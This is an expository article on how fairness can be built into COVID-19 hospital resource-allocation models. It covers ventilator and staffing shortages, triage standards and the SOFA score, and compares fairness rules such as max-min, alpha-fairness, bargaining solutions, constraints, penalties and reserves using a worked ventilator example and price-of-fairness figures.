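# Building fairness into hospital resource-allocation models during the COVID-19 pandemic

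## The shortage and the decisions it forced

Hospital resource-allocation models are mathematical tools for dividing scarce beds, ventilators, staff or drugs among patients, hospitals or regions. Researchers built many of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand for intensive care exceeded supply in many places. These models normally compute the division that yields the greatest total benefit, such as the most survivors. Because that division can leave one group of patients, or a whole district, with almost nothing, researchers also looked for ways to build fairness into the models. To do so, they had to decide what fairness meant, a question that doctors, ethicists and officials were also arguing over at the time in cases involving real patients.

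### What ran short

By March 2020, doctors in Italy had already proposed directing intensive-care beds and ventilators to the patients who could benefit most. In Daegu, the centre of South Korea's first outbreak, some people died at home while waiting for a hospital bed. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) described both cases and reported that the United States had between 68,000 and 85,000 intensive-care beds for adults. The country also had about 62,000 full-featured ventilators (machines that breathe for a patient whose lungs have failed), another 10,000 to 20,000 in a national stockpile, and 98,000 simpler ones that could be used in an emergency. The article compared this supply with a scenario it called moderate, in which 5% of the population would catch the virus and 960,000 people would need intensive care.

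The number of respiratory therapists, the specialists who set up and adjust ventilators, was probably a tighter limit than the number of machines. California law requires one therapist for every four ventilated patients. American community hospitals employed about 76,000 therapists full time, or roughly 25,000 per shift with three shifts a day. At California's ratio, 25,000 therapists could care for 100,000 patients, so the country could have run out of therapists with 70,000 machines still idle. Even that estimate is generous because it assumes that every therapist works seven days a week and none are ill. With five-day weeks, the limit drops to a little over 70,000 patients, about as many as the full-featured machines and the stockpile could have served without the simpler ventilators.

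Experience confirmed this calculation. Four months later, Hanfling and Hick (2020), in *Rapid Expert Consultation on Staffing Considerations for Crisis Standards of Care*, advised the US government that space had not been a key limit, but that the supply of critical-care nurses and respiratory therapists had become a national problem. Staffing is also the most flexible of a hospital's resources. Most American intensive-care units assign one nurse to two patients. A hospital under strain can assign each nurse three or four, or have one critical-care nurse supervise colleagues from other wards who together care for six patients. Respiratory therapists are harder to spread across more patients because no related profession can fill in for them.

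This elasticity complicates modeling because a unit's capacity is partly a choice. A unit with ten nurses on shift can take 20 patients or 40, depending on the standard of care its managers will accept. Hanfling and Hick concede that the effect of some staffing patterns on patients is unclear.

Hospitals also ran short of protective equipment, dialysis, sedatives and oxygen, according to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a retrospective paper from the US National Academy of Medicine. Some hospitals' oxygen delivery systems could not keep up with the flow that COVID-19 patients needed. The paper distinguishes resources that a patient either gets or does not get, such as a ventilator, from those that doctors can dilute or substitute, such as dialysis sessions and many drugs. The strain continued after the first wave. In late February 2021 the US health department's inspector general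 interviewed 320 hospitals. Of these, 56 had 90% of their intensive-care beds occupied and 38 had reported a critical staffing shortage, according to *Hospitals versus the pandemic, told through 10 stats* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Patients, hospitals, regions

People made allocation decisions at three levels, and fairness means something different at each.

Bedside decisions concern which patient gets a free bed or ventilator and whether someone already on a ventilator should keep it. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, call the initial decision front-end triage and the later reassessment back-end triage. Their records come from a New York City hospital system that owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic and put 2,365 patients on ventilation between March and June 2020. Those patients used 24,138 ventilator-days, or about ten days each. Giving a ventilator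 to one person therefore usually meant withholding it from everyone who arrived in the following week, which created pressure to reassess patients already on ventilators. Emanuel and colleagues argue that doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to save another with a better prognosis, and that hospitals should tell patients this on admission. The National Academy of Medicine paper is more cautious and recommends that more than one expert agree that the difference in likely survival is significant.

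Another decision, made above the level of the individual hospital, was which hospital should take a patient. COVID-19 often overwhelmed one hospital while others in the same city had room, and a coordination centre could even out the load. One such system around Detroit arranged about 1,000 transfers in the spring of 2020, and the Netherlands ran a national version. Fairness here concerns both the burden on each hospital and whether a patient's chances depend on which emergency department was nearest. Hospitals did not always cooperate, and some American hospitals refused transfers because of the patient's insurance.

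States and national governments make the broadest decisions, sending stockpiled ventilators, protective equipment, drugs and emergency staff to regions. According to Hanfling and Hick, nearly 40 of the 50 US states had hotspots in July 2020, too many for outside teams to reach them all. Officials have to choose a basis for dividing resources among regions. Allocation by population sends as much to a quiet region as to an equally populous one in the middle of a surge, even though it looks even-handed. Emanuel and Persad (2023), in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources*, count allocation by population instead of disease burden among the pandemic's mistakes.

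The levels depend on each other. The National Academy of Medicine paper describes a clinician who was preparing to ration ventilators without knowing that the state had just delivered several to the hospital. Someone told the clinician in time. A model that covers only the bedside treats the shortage as fixed, even when a transfer or delivery might have ended it.

### Crisis standards of care and the SOFA score

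American planners had prepared for bedside rationing through crisis standards of care, which are rules for changing normal care, including rationing, when demand exceeds what a health system can supply. Hick and Hanfling (2020) set out the scheme that March in *Rapid Expert Consultation on Crisis Standards of Care for the COVID-19 Pandemic*. A hospital under pressure moves from conventional care to contingency care, in which it improvises but patients get something functionally equivalent to the usual treatment. Crisis care begins when equivalence is no longer possible. The goal then shifts from doing the best for each patient to saving the most lives across the whole group, and Hick and Hanfling want someone other than the treating doctor to make the triage decisions. In a covering letter, the committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, explained that when resources are sufficient, the best result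 for the group is the sum of the best results for its members, but when they are scarce, doing the best for each patient no longer produces the best result for the group.

States were unevenly prepared. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) found 31 state plans, of which 18 had strong ethical grounding and only 16 had clear triggers and lines of responsibility. The National Academy of Medicine paper reports that no American hospital openly rationed ventilators under such a plan. It also reports confidential accounts of many doctors who had quietly decided against ventilating patients they would have ventilated in normal times. The formal rules are therefore better evidence of what planners thought defensible than of what happened.

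To save the most lives, a triage team has to predict who will survive, and most US protocols relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to do this. A working group of European intensive-care specialists devised the score in 1994 to describe how sick a patient was, and warned that it did not predict outcomes. It gives each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain, kidneys) 0 to 4 points based on the worst readings of the past 24 hours. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means more organ failure.

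Triage planners used the SOFA score to predict deaths anyway, with poor results for COVID-19. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, examined 2,648 COVID-19 patients at the Yale New Haven hospitals. They calculated the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. SOFA reached 0.679 and age alone 0.795. Among 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, SOFA did better than age, at 0.735 against 0.628, which suggests that the problem was applying an old score to a new disease. Many protocols gave lower priority to patients with 6 points or more because they were considered unlikely to survive, but only 33% of such patients in the Yale group died. A revised score, SOFA-2, has since appeared, but it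 is only slightly better. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, put it at 0.79, against 0.77 for the original.

### What an allocation should aim at

Suppose one ventilator is free and two patients will die without it. A woman of 70 has a 60% chance of surviving on the machine and could then expect to live 12 more years. A man of 35 has a 50% chance and could expect 45 more. Saving the most lives means choosing the woman. Saving the most life-years means choosing the man, whose expected gain is 22.5 years compared with her 7.2. Giving both an equal chance means tossing a coin. Giving priority to the worse off favours the man, whether "worse off" means sicker or having had less of a life so far. First come, first served gives the machine to whoever reached the hospital earlier. All five aims have respectable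 defenders, and a hospital cannot choose between them by arithmetic.

The 2020 article by Emanuel and colleagues is the usual reference point. It names four values: maximising benefits, treating people equally, giving priority to the worst off, and promoting or rewarding instrumental value, by which the authors mean a person's usefulness to others in the pandemic, such as a nurse's. None of them, they argue, is enough alone. Their six recommendations put the values in a rough order:

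1. Maximising benefits comes first. Doctors should save as many patients as possible who have a reasonable life expectancy, and should compare length of life only between patients with similar chances of survival. They should leave future quality of life out.
2. Front-line health workers, and others who keep critical infrastructure running, get priority, because other people's survival depends on them.
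3. Among patients with similar prognoses a lottery decides, and order of arrival does not.
4. The rules differ by resource and follow the evidence. Older people come soon after health workers for a vaccine, while prognosis may favour younger people for a ventilator.
5. Having taken part in vaccine or treatment research breaks ties.
6. The same rules cover patients with COVID-19 and patients with anything else.

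The objections to first come, first served are as much practical as moral. The rule favours people who live near a hospital, draws crowds, and penalises those who fell ill late because they had followed public health advice. Walsh and colleagues add that poor transport and distrust of the health system also make some people arrive late, though they grant that the rule is simple to run. A lottery avoids these biases and treats everyone as a moral equal, but it ignores who is likely to live.

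The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes soon objected, in *Pandemic Justice*, that the four values are inconsistent with one another. Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) report in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* that US planners widely rejected life-years as a goal because they count against disabled people, older people and racial groups with shorter life expectancy. In their 2023 restatement, Emanuel and Persad name five values, now give prominence to mitigating unfair disadvantage, and let the values' relative weights vary with context.

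Rhodes is right that the values can require contradictory decisions, as the two patients above show. Ranking or weighting them is a reasonable answer for a committee, which can use judgement in a hard case. It helps a modeller less, because a model needs an exact cut-off for when survival chances count as "similar", and the 2020 article gives none. If 60% and 50% are similar, life expectancy affects the decision; if not, the woman gets the ventilator.

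### What a model contains, and how to judge its answer

An optimisation model has decision variables, which represent the planner's choices; an objective, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise; and constraints, which are the limits any plan must respect. In a minimal ventilator model, *x*ᵢ is 1 if patient *i* gets a machine and 0 if not, and *p*ᵢ is how much a machine would raise that patient's chance of survival. The computer picks the *x*ᵢ that maximise the sum of *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to two constraints: the number of ventilated patients cannot exceed the number of machines, and it cannot exceed four times the number of therapists on shift. In a model for transfers, the variables are the numbers of patients moved from one hospital to another, and in a model for a stockpile, they are the numbers of machines shipped to each region.

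The total benefit calculated by such a model is its nominal efficiency, a figure that holds only under the model's own data and assumptions. In *Data-Driven Methods to Monitor, Model, Forecast and Control Covid-19 Pandemic*, Alamo, Reina and Milla Gata (2020) include resource allocation among the problems that optimisation can address, and warn that case counts understated infections and that governments kept changing their criteria. Hospital data had similar faults. When asked how many critical-care beds were available, some hospitals counted only staffed beds and others counted every bed.

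Equity is a separate property. It describes how evenly a plan spreads benefits or access, or how much it favours the worse off. Suppose there are 100 ventilators and two towns, each with at least 100 patients who will die without one. If 62% of ventilated patients survive in the first town and 60% in the second, the most efficient plan sends every ventilator to the first and saves 62 people. An even split saves 61. The more efficient plan leaves the second town with no ventilators in order to save one more expected survivor, and the two-percentage-point gap behind it could easily be an error in the data.

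Something similar happened with tests, vaccines and antibody drugs. Health authorities set up online booking and mass sites to move fast. According to the National Academy of Medicine paper, those choices further disadvantaged people without computers, transport or good information.

Perceived equity is whether the people affected by an allocation judge it to be fair. An allocation can seem unfair even when its planners meant to be impartial. A SOFA threshold does not use race, yet at Yale's hospitals Tolchin and colleagues found that about 20% of Black patients and 14% of white patients scored 6 or higher. After adjustment for age, insurance and other illnesses, the odds of such a score were still 1.49 times as high for Black patients. Yale never activated its triage protocol, but if it had, a rule meant to save the most lives would have given Black patients lower priority more often, based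 on a score that predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly. The family of a patient who lost priority under that threshold would have had little reason to accept the model's total as a justification.

People also judge things that an objective function leaves out, such as who made the decision and whether officials are being candid. In *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, a set of interviews from the pandemic's second year, an Idaho doctor recalled that all the intensive-care specialists thought a crisis should be declared, while their administrators denied there was a crisis. The doctor said this felt, at best, like having one's own experience dismissed.

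## Theory: ways to write fairness into a model

A modeller can write fairness into a model in four ways. The first is to change the objective so that the computer maximises something other than the plain total. The second is to add a constraint that rules out plans that are too unequal, and the third is to add a penalty that lowers a plan's score as inequality grows. The fourth is to split the supply into reserves, each with its own order of priority, before comparing any patients. A lottery can be added to any of these to break ties between patients.

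Most of the theory concerns the objective. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general problem in a form equivalent to this:

maximise *W*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ) over all plans that the supply allows.

Each *u*ᵢ is the benefit, or utility, that a plan gives to party *i*. *W* is the social welfare function, a formula that combines the parties' benefits into one number. Before choosing *W*, the modeller must decide who the parties are (patients, age groups, hospitals, regions) and what counts as a benefit (a machine, a survivor, a year of life). These choices can affect the result as much as the formula does.

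### A hundred ventilators

Take an invented case. A hospital system has 100 ventilators and two groups of 100 patients, all of whom will die without one. On a ventilator, a patient in group A survives with probability 0.6 and a patient in group B with probability 0.4. If A receives *x* machines, B receives 100 − *x*, and the expected numbers of survivors are

*u*A = 0.6*x* and *u*B = 0.4(100 − *x*), which add up to 40 + 0.2*x*.

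Each machine that moves from B to A therefore adds a fifth of a survivor to the total.

This example treats each group as a party. If each patient were a party instead, rules based on the worst-off party would be useless, because half of the 200 patients get no machine under any plan, so the worst-off patient's benefit is always zero. Drawing lots within each group solves this problem by letting the modeller compare patients' chances instead of their outcomes. For example, if A has 60 machines and allots them at random, each patient in A has a 60% chance of getting a machine and a 36% chance of surviving.

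### The sum, the worst-off and everyone in between

The utilitarian rule adds up the benefits:

*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ.

It sends all 100 ventilators to A and saves 60 people. The argument for it is that every life counts equally. Its weakness, as in the earlier case of the two towns, is that even a small difference in survival rates would leave B with nothing.

The max-min rule chooses the plan in which the worst-off party does as well as possible:

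*W* = min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ).

In the example, it equalises the number of survivors in each group. Setting 0.6*x* equal to 0.4(100 − *x*) gives *x* = 40, so A gets 40 machines, B gets 60, and 24 people survive in each group, 48 in total. B receives more machines because each machine saves fewer people there.

The usual defence of max-min comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people agreeing on rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He argued that no rational person would accept a policy that left her worst off unless every other policy would have left her even worse off. Rawls was writing about the design of social institutions, so applying his argument to ventilators extends it. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to defend maximising the sum. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 200 patients has a 30% chance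 of surviving if A gets everything, but only 24% under max-min. The two disagree about how much a person behind the veil should fear the worst position, which cannot be settled mathematically.

Max-min also sets no limit on how many total survivors can be lost to help the worse-off group. If survival in B were 0.05 instead of 0.4, equalising survivors would take about 92 of the 100 machines for B, and fewer than 10 people would survive in all, when 60 could have. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, start from the intuition that those in greatest need deserve some priority, but not without limit on what others lose. Most of the compromise rules below are attempts to express that intuition.

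Another fault of max-min is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off party. For example, one of three hospitals may be so short of staff that it can save at most 10 patients, however many machines it receives. A plan with 10 survivors at each hospital then has the same minimum as a plan with 10, 20 and 20, so max-min treats them as equally good. The lexicographic version, or leximax, breaks the tie in favour of 10, 20 and 20, because it first maximises the lowest benefit, then holds that value fixed and maximises the second lowest, and so on.

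Chen and Hooker's 2020 paper also works through a problem of siting disaster shelters, in which some neighbourhoods are so far from every possible site that they stay badly off however much priority they get. Considering only those neighbourhoods would miss what the plan could do for the next worst off. Leximax takes more computing, because the modeller has to solve a series of problems, up to one for each party. A single objective with steeply falling weights can reproduce it, but the weights differ so much in size that the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

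### Alpha-fairness and proportional fairness

Alpha-fairness is a family of formulas that runs from the sum to max-min as one parameter, α, increases:

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, and *W* = Σ log *u*ᵢ for α = 1.

At α = 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. When α is above zero, each further survivor in a group adds less to the score than the one before, so the formula favours the group with fewer survivors. As α grows without limit, it approaches max-min. In the example, the best ratio of A's machines to B's is 1.5 raised to the power (1 − α)/α, which gives the following divisions.

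| α | Ventilators to A / B | Survivors in A / B | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 83.5 / 16.5 | 50.1 / 6.6 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 60 / 40 | 36 / 16 | 52 |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 30 / 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 44.9 / 55.1 | 27.0 / 22.0 | 49.0 |
| No limit | 40 / 60 | 24 / 24 | 48 |

The parameter α sets the exchange rate between survivors in different groups. If one group has *u*ⱼ survivors and another has the smaller number *u*ᵢ, a small gain in the second group offsets a loss (*u*ⱼ/*u*ᵢ)^α times as large in the first. With 30 survivors in group A and 20 in group B, one more survivor in B is worth 1.5 in A at α = 1, and 2.25 at α = 2. As Chen and Hooker complain, α has no meaning outside the formula, so a hospital has nothing to base its choice on. Some researchers have tried to estimate such weights from questionnaires.

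The case α = 1 is called proportional fairness and has its own literature. A plan is proportionally fair if, under a switch to any other plan, the parties' percentage changes would add up to zero or less. Switching from the even split to giving everything to A would double A's survivors, a gain of 100%, and leave B with none, a loss of 100%. These changes add up to zero, so the switch is no improvement.

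For two parties, this is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash derived from four axioms in 1950. They require that the plan waste nothing, treat identical parties identically, and stay the same when someone rescales a party's benefits or removes options that nobody would have chosen.

Lowering B's survival rate from 0.4 to 0.05 rescales B's benefits, so under the rescaling axiom proportional fairness still gives B 50 machines, though they would now save two or three people. Some people will see that as respect for B's equal claim. Chen and Hooker object that the axiom rules out comparing one party's gain with another's, which judging fairness seems to require.

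Bargaining theory also measures each party's gain from what it would have if the talks failed. In the example, everyone starts from zero. Suppose instead that A's hospital already owns 60 of the machines and the groups bargain only over the other 40. The rule then maximises the product of the gains, (0.6*x* − 36) × 0.4(100 − *x*), which gives 80 machines to A and 20 to B. This splits the 40 machines evenly and preserves A's earlier advantage.

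### Kalai-Smorodinsky: equal shares of one's own best

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different bargaining solution in 1975. It compares each party with the best that party could have had if nobody else needed anything. When every party starts from nothing, the rule finds the largest fraction β such that

*u*ᵢ = β × (party *i*'s best possible benefit), for every party.

Group A's best is 60 survivors and group B's is 40. The largest feasible β is one half, which means 30 survivors in A, 20 in B, and 50 machines each. This matches the proportional fairness result, but the two can differ when the groups are different sizes. If A had only 40 patients, proportional fairness would put all 40 on ventilators and give the other 60 machines to B. Kalai-Smorodinsky would give A about 29 machines and B about 71, because B could use all 100 machines and A only 40, so giving each group the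 same fraction of its best takes more machines for B.

Under this rule, one party that needs a very large amount of resources to benefit can limit what everyone else gets. For example, a field hospital might be unable to open unless it takes every respiratory therapist in the region. Any plan that helps other hospitals then gives the field hospital none of its best possible outcome, so β is zero and, taken literally, the rule gives nobody anything. Chen and Hooker point out this anomaly and note that the rule has no parameter a planner could use to moderate it.

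Technical papers often use "max-min fairness" for a rule that maximises the smallest of these fractions, but others use it for a rule that maximises the smallest raw benefit. In the ventilator example, A gets 40 machines if the rule compares survivors, and 50 if it compares either machines received or fractions of each group's best. A reader therefore cannot tell which group a model favours from the term "max-min fair" alone.

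### The Hooker-Williams threshold and its repair

John Hooker and H. Paul Williams published a rule in 2012 that gives priority to the worst-off until doing so becomes too expensive, and then switches to the sum. It has one parameter, Δ, in the same unit as the benefits. For two parties the formula is

*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ if the two benefits differ by Δ or more, and *W* = 2 min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + Δ otherwise.

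The added Δ keeps the score from jumping where the two halves meet. For *n* parties it becomes

*W* = (*n* − 1)Δ + Σ max(*u*ᵢ − Δ, *u*min),

where *u*min is the lowest benefit. Any party within Δ of the lowest counts as disadvantaged, and the formula treats it as if it had only the lowest benefit. That multiplies the weight on the worst-off party. At Δ = 0 the rule is the plain sum, and at a large enough Δ it is max-min.

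In the ventilator example, giving all 100 machines to A scores 60. The max-min plan, with 24 survivors in each group, scores 48 + Δ. Once Δ exceeds 12, the max-min plan scores higher, and the recommended number of machines for A drops from 100 to 40. No value of Δ produces an even split of machines or any other allocation between these two.

With two groups, Δ is therefore the largest number of expected survivors that the planner will give up to make the groups equal. A committee could discuss that more easily than it could discuss α.

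The rule has a defect when there are three or more parties, because benefits that exceed the lowest by less than Δ do not affect the score. In the three-hospital example with Δ = 15, the plan with 10, 10 and 10 survivors and the plan with 10, 20 and 20 both score 60, so a computer could return either.

The score can fall when a plan becomes more equal. A plan with 10, 12 and 40 survivors at three hospitals scores 75. Moving five survivors from the best-off hospital to the middle one gives 10, 17 and 35, and the score drops to 70, because the best-off hospital's loss counts and the middle one's gain does not. This violates the Pigou-Dalton condition, a standard test for inequality measures, which requires that a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one not lower the score.

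Chen and Hooker's 2020 correction replaces max-min in the formula with leximax. The computer first maximises the Hooker-Williams function and keeps only the lowest benefit from the solution. It then fixes that value and maximises a second function, which gives extra weight to the second-lowest benefit. It continues with the next-lowest benefit until it reaches a party outside the band, then maximises the plain sum. In the three-hospital case, the second function gives the allocation 10, 10 and 10 a score of 50 and the allocation 10, 20 and 20 a score of 70, which breaks the tie.

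The repaired functions can still fail the Pigou-Dalton test, but they pass a weaker one in which everyone above some level gives up an equal amount and everyone below some lower level receives an equal amount.

The repair's practical importance depends on the data. Chen and Hooker tested it on a problem that Hooker and Williams had used, with 33 groups of patients who needed pacemakers, hip replacements, heart surgery, transplants or kidney dialysis. The budget could not cover everyone, and each group had to get its treatment in full or not at all. Chen and Hooker measured benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health.

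Under the original rule, most dialysis patients got treatment only once Δ exceeded about 5.6 years, and the average benefit never fell more than 7% below its maximum of 7.54. Under the repaired rule, the first dialysis group got treatment at Δ = 0.3, and at high values of Δ the average benefit fell to 5.94, a loss of 21%. The loss under the original rule had looked small partly because the rule did not account for most of the badly-off patients. Chen and Hooker warn that the cost and clinical data are out of date and that nobody should take the results as medical advice.

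In their figures, giving fairness more weight does not always lower the average. In one version of the calculation, raising Δ from 14 to 15 increased the average from 5.94 to 6.33 years. Because whole groups move in and out of treatment together, some settings give a plan that is both less fair and lower on average than the plan at a higher setting. A planner can discard these settings, but finding them requires solving the model for a range of Δ values.

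### Fairness as a constraint

A constraint limits which plans are allowed without changing the objective. For example, the modeller might require that the number of ventilators given to each group differ by no more than 20. The best plan then gives A the maximum allowed, 60 ventilators, and 52 patients survive in total. Each further reduction of the limit by one ventilator lowers that total by a tenth of a survivor. A limit like this is easier to explain than α or Δ, and auditors can check afterwards whether the hospital kept to it.

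The modeller still has to say what should be equal. Anahideh, Kang and Nezami (2020), in *Fair and Diverse Allocation of Scarce Resources*, wrote two such requirements for distributing vaccines and treatments in Chicago. Under what they call geographical diversity, each district's supply per resident must lie within a tolerance of the city average:

| *x*ⱼ / *N*ⱼ − *X* / *N* | ≤ ε for every district *j*,

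where *x*ⱼ is the district's supply, *N*ⱼ its population, and *X* and *N* are the totals for the city. Under social fairness, the average supply per person exposed to the virus must be about the same for every social group, by income, race or gender.

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, and each is home to one social group. The first has 100 exposed people and the second has 300. With 100 doses to distribute, equality per resident means 50 doses each, while equality per exposed person means 25 and 75. No plan satisfies both exactly, so each requirement has its own tolerance. Anahideh and her co-authors look for a plan within both tolerances. To speed up the search, they allow fractional doses and combine the two gaps into one weighted score, then adjust the weight by repeated halving until the plan meets both.

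When patients either get a machine or do not, a common fairness criterion is parity between groups. The demographic parity ratio is the lowest group allocation rate divided by the highest. It is 0% when A gets everything and 100% when each group gets 50 machines. Under max-min, 40% of A and 60% of B get a machine, so the ratio is 67%. The limit of 20 machines described above also gives 67%, but with 60 machines for A and 40 for B, so the ratio alone does not show which group had the lower rate.

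Chen and Hooker (2022) criticize parity measures in general. These measures do not account for how much good an allocation does, and they require the modeller to decide which groups deserve protection, with no clear principle to guide that choice beyond what the law requires.

A constraint also holds no matter how much it reduces the total number of survivors. If B's survival rate fell to 0.05, a rule of equal access would still give B half the ventilators. A constraint on outcomes can become impossible to meet. Guaranteeing B 24 survivors takes 60 ventilators at a survival rate of 0.4 but 120 at a rate of 0.2, and then the model has no solution. Tolerances and a ceiling on the total loss both reduce this danger.

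### Fairness as a penalty

A fairness penalty is a term that lowers a model's score as inequality grows, scaled by a chosen weight *w*:

score = total benefit − *w* × inequality.

If inequality means the gap in ventilators, the score in the example is 40 + 0.2*x* − *w* |2*x* − 100|. Moving one ventilator from A to B reduces the number of survivors by 0.2 and narrows the gap by two ventilators, so the move raises the score only if *w* is above 0.1. The model allocates every ventilator to A when *w* is 0.09 and divides them equally when *w* is 0.11. When *w* is 0.1, those two plans and all the plans between them have the same score.

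Tightening the constraint on the gap by one machine worsens the objective by 0.1, which equals the critical weight because the penalty applies to the same gap that the constraint limits. However, a planner can reach a 60/40 split with a constraint but not reliably with this penalty.

The result also depends on the unit used in the penalty. If the penalty falls on the gap in survivors, moving a machine from A to B narrows the gap by one survivor (0.6 fewer in A and 0.4 more in B). Once *w* exceeds 0.2, the model allocates 40 machines to A and 60 to B. Changing "ventilators" to "survivors" in the penalty while leaving the weight at 0.15 therefore moves the plan from an even split back to giving A every machine.

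Such jumps occur when the total, the penalty and the limits are all linear. An optimal plan can then always be found at a corner of the set of allowed plans, and changing the weight has no effect until another corner scores better. Mixing the sum with max-min also produces jumps. If the score is (1 − λ) times the total plus λ times the lower group's survivors, the answer jumps from 100 machines for A to 40 when λ passes one third. Models with many groups have more corners and usually smaller jumps.

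A penalty on the square of the gap avoids them. In the example, the best gap is then 0.05/*w* machines for any weight above 0.0005, so a weight of 0.001 gives 75 machines to A and 25 to B, and a weight of 0.005 gives 55 and 45. Alpha-fairness is smooth for a similar reason, since its curves bend. But the computation is harder, and the weight is even harder for a committee to interpret. Choosing a weight is also difficult when a computer learns a triage policy with a fairness penalty in its training score.

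Modellers often take the inequality term from economics. The best-known measure is the Gini coefficient, which averages the differences between all pairs of parties and divides by the mean. In one common form it is

*G* = Σ |*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ| / (*n* Σ *u*ᵢ), with each pair counted once.

For two groups, the measure is 0.5 when group A has all the survivors, 0.1 when the machines are split evenly, and 0 under max-min. It has no unit, so it is awkward to combine with a number of survivors.

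One published model for distributing food-bank supplies multiplies total benefit by 1 − *G*, so that users don't have to choose a weight. For two groups, though, the product equals the total benefit minus half the gap between their benefits, so the formula still contains a weight of one half, which nobody has argued for. In the ventilator example, this weight gives the max-min plan because it is above 0.2.

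Chen and Hooker's deeper objection to all such measures is that equality is not the same as fairness. Saving 20 people in each group while leaving 17 ventilators idle is exactly as equal as saving 24 in each. The total-benefit term prevents this waste here, but an inequality measure may still reward evening out the shares of two well-off parties as much as helping a very poor one.

### Reserves

The rules described so far all convert competing values into one score. A reserve system instead divides the supply into categories, each with its own order of priority. Some ventilators might go to the patients most likely to survive, some to health workers, and some to patients chosen by lottery.

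The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez worked out the theory for pandemic rationing. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that they began by examining how planners had turned ethical principles into rules for ventilators and intensive-care beds. It quotes the warning by Emanuel and colleagues (2020) that people will differ over how much weight each value deserves. With reserves, a group that disagrees about weights can bargain over how many units go in each category.

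The method comes from matching theory, which economists also use to assign pupils to schools. Each patient applies to a category for which they qualify. Each category provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of units it holds, and rejects the rest, who apply to another category. The process stops when no rejected patient has another category to apply to. Ganesh, Ghosal and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Healthcare Rationing to Maximize Dynamic Utilities*, list the properties this guarantees: only eligible patients receive a unit, no unit stays idle while someone eligible for it goes without, and nobody loses a unit to a patient with lower priority in the same category.

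Patients who qualify in more than one category complicate the matching. Suppose one ventilator is reserved for health workers and one for residents of a poor district. A nurse who lives in the district qualifies for both, while a bus driver who lives there qualifies only for the second. If the nurse takes the district's ventilator, the driver gets nothing and the health workers' ventilator may go unused. The "smart reserves" procedure of Pathak and his colleagues assigns patients to categories so that as many units as possible are used.

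That procedure assumes that every category's priorities come from one underlying ranking of patients. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) drops this assumption, so one category can rank patients by age and another by occupation. It also seeks a rule under which patients gain nothing by hiding that they qualify for a category.

Suppose the planner reserves 30 of the 100 ventilators for group B and gives the other 70 to the patients most likely to survive. Group A gets 70, group B gets 30, and 54 people survive. If group B had only 20 patients, the 10 spare ventilators would go to group A, whereas a rigid quota would leave them unused.

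The order in which the planner fills the categories can also change the result. Suppose the 70 open machines are allocated by a lottery open to both groups. If the planner fills the reserve first, 30 patients in B get machines, and B's other 70 patients enter the lottery with A's 100. B can then expect about 59 machines in total. If the planner holds the lottery first, B can expect 35 machines from it and then receives the 30 reserved ones, for a total of 65. The reserve is 30 machines in both cases, so a hospital that publishes only the size of its reserve has not fully stated its rule.

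Reserves can also work as constraints inside an optimisation model. Ganesh and colleagues give each category a daily quota and maximise the total benefit within the quotas. They assume that the benefit of treating someone is multiplied by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each day of delay. Their method makes the best choice each day without knowing who will be available later. They prove that a planner with perfect foresight could do at most 1 + δ times as well, which is less than double. They also report that the exact benefit values do not affect the outcome as long as they rank patients correctly. Planners therefore don't have to agree on exact values, but they still have to set the quotas, and a larger reserve for B reduces the number of survivors, just as a heavier penalty does.

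### The price of fairness

Because all these rules give up some total benefit, it helps to measure the loss in the same way for each. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, ask how a planner should design the objective for an allocation problem. A year earlier they had introduced the usual measure, the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) / highest possible total.

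For the ventilators, the highest possible total is 60.

| Rule | Ventilators to A / B | Survivors in A / B | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 60 | 0% |
| 30 reserved for B, the rest by survival | 70 / 30 | 42 / 12 | 54 | 10% |
| Gap of at most 20 machines | 60 / 40 | 36 / 16 | 52 | 13.3% |
| Equal access, proportional fairness, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 / 50 | 30 / 20 | 50 | 16.7% |
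| Max-min or leximax on survivors | 40 / 60 | 24 / 24 | 48 | 20% |

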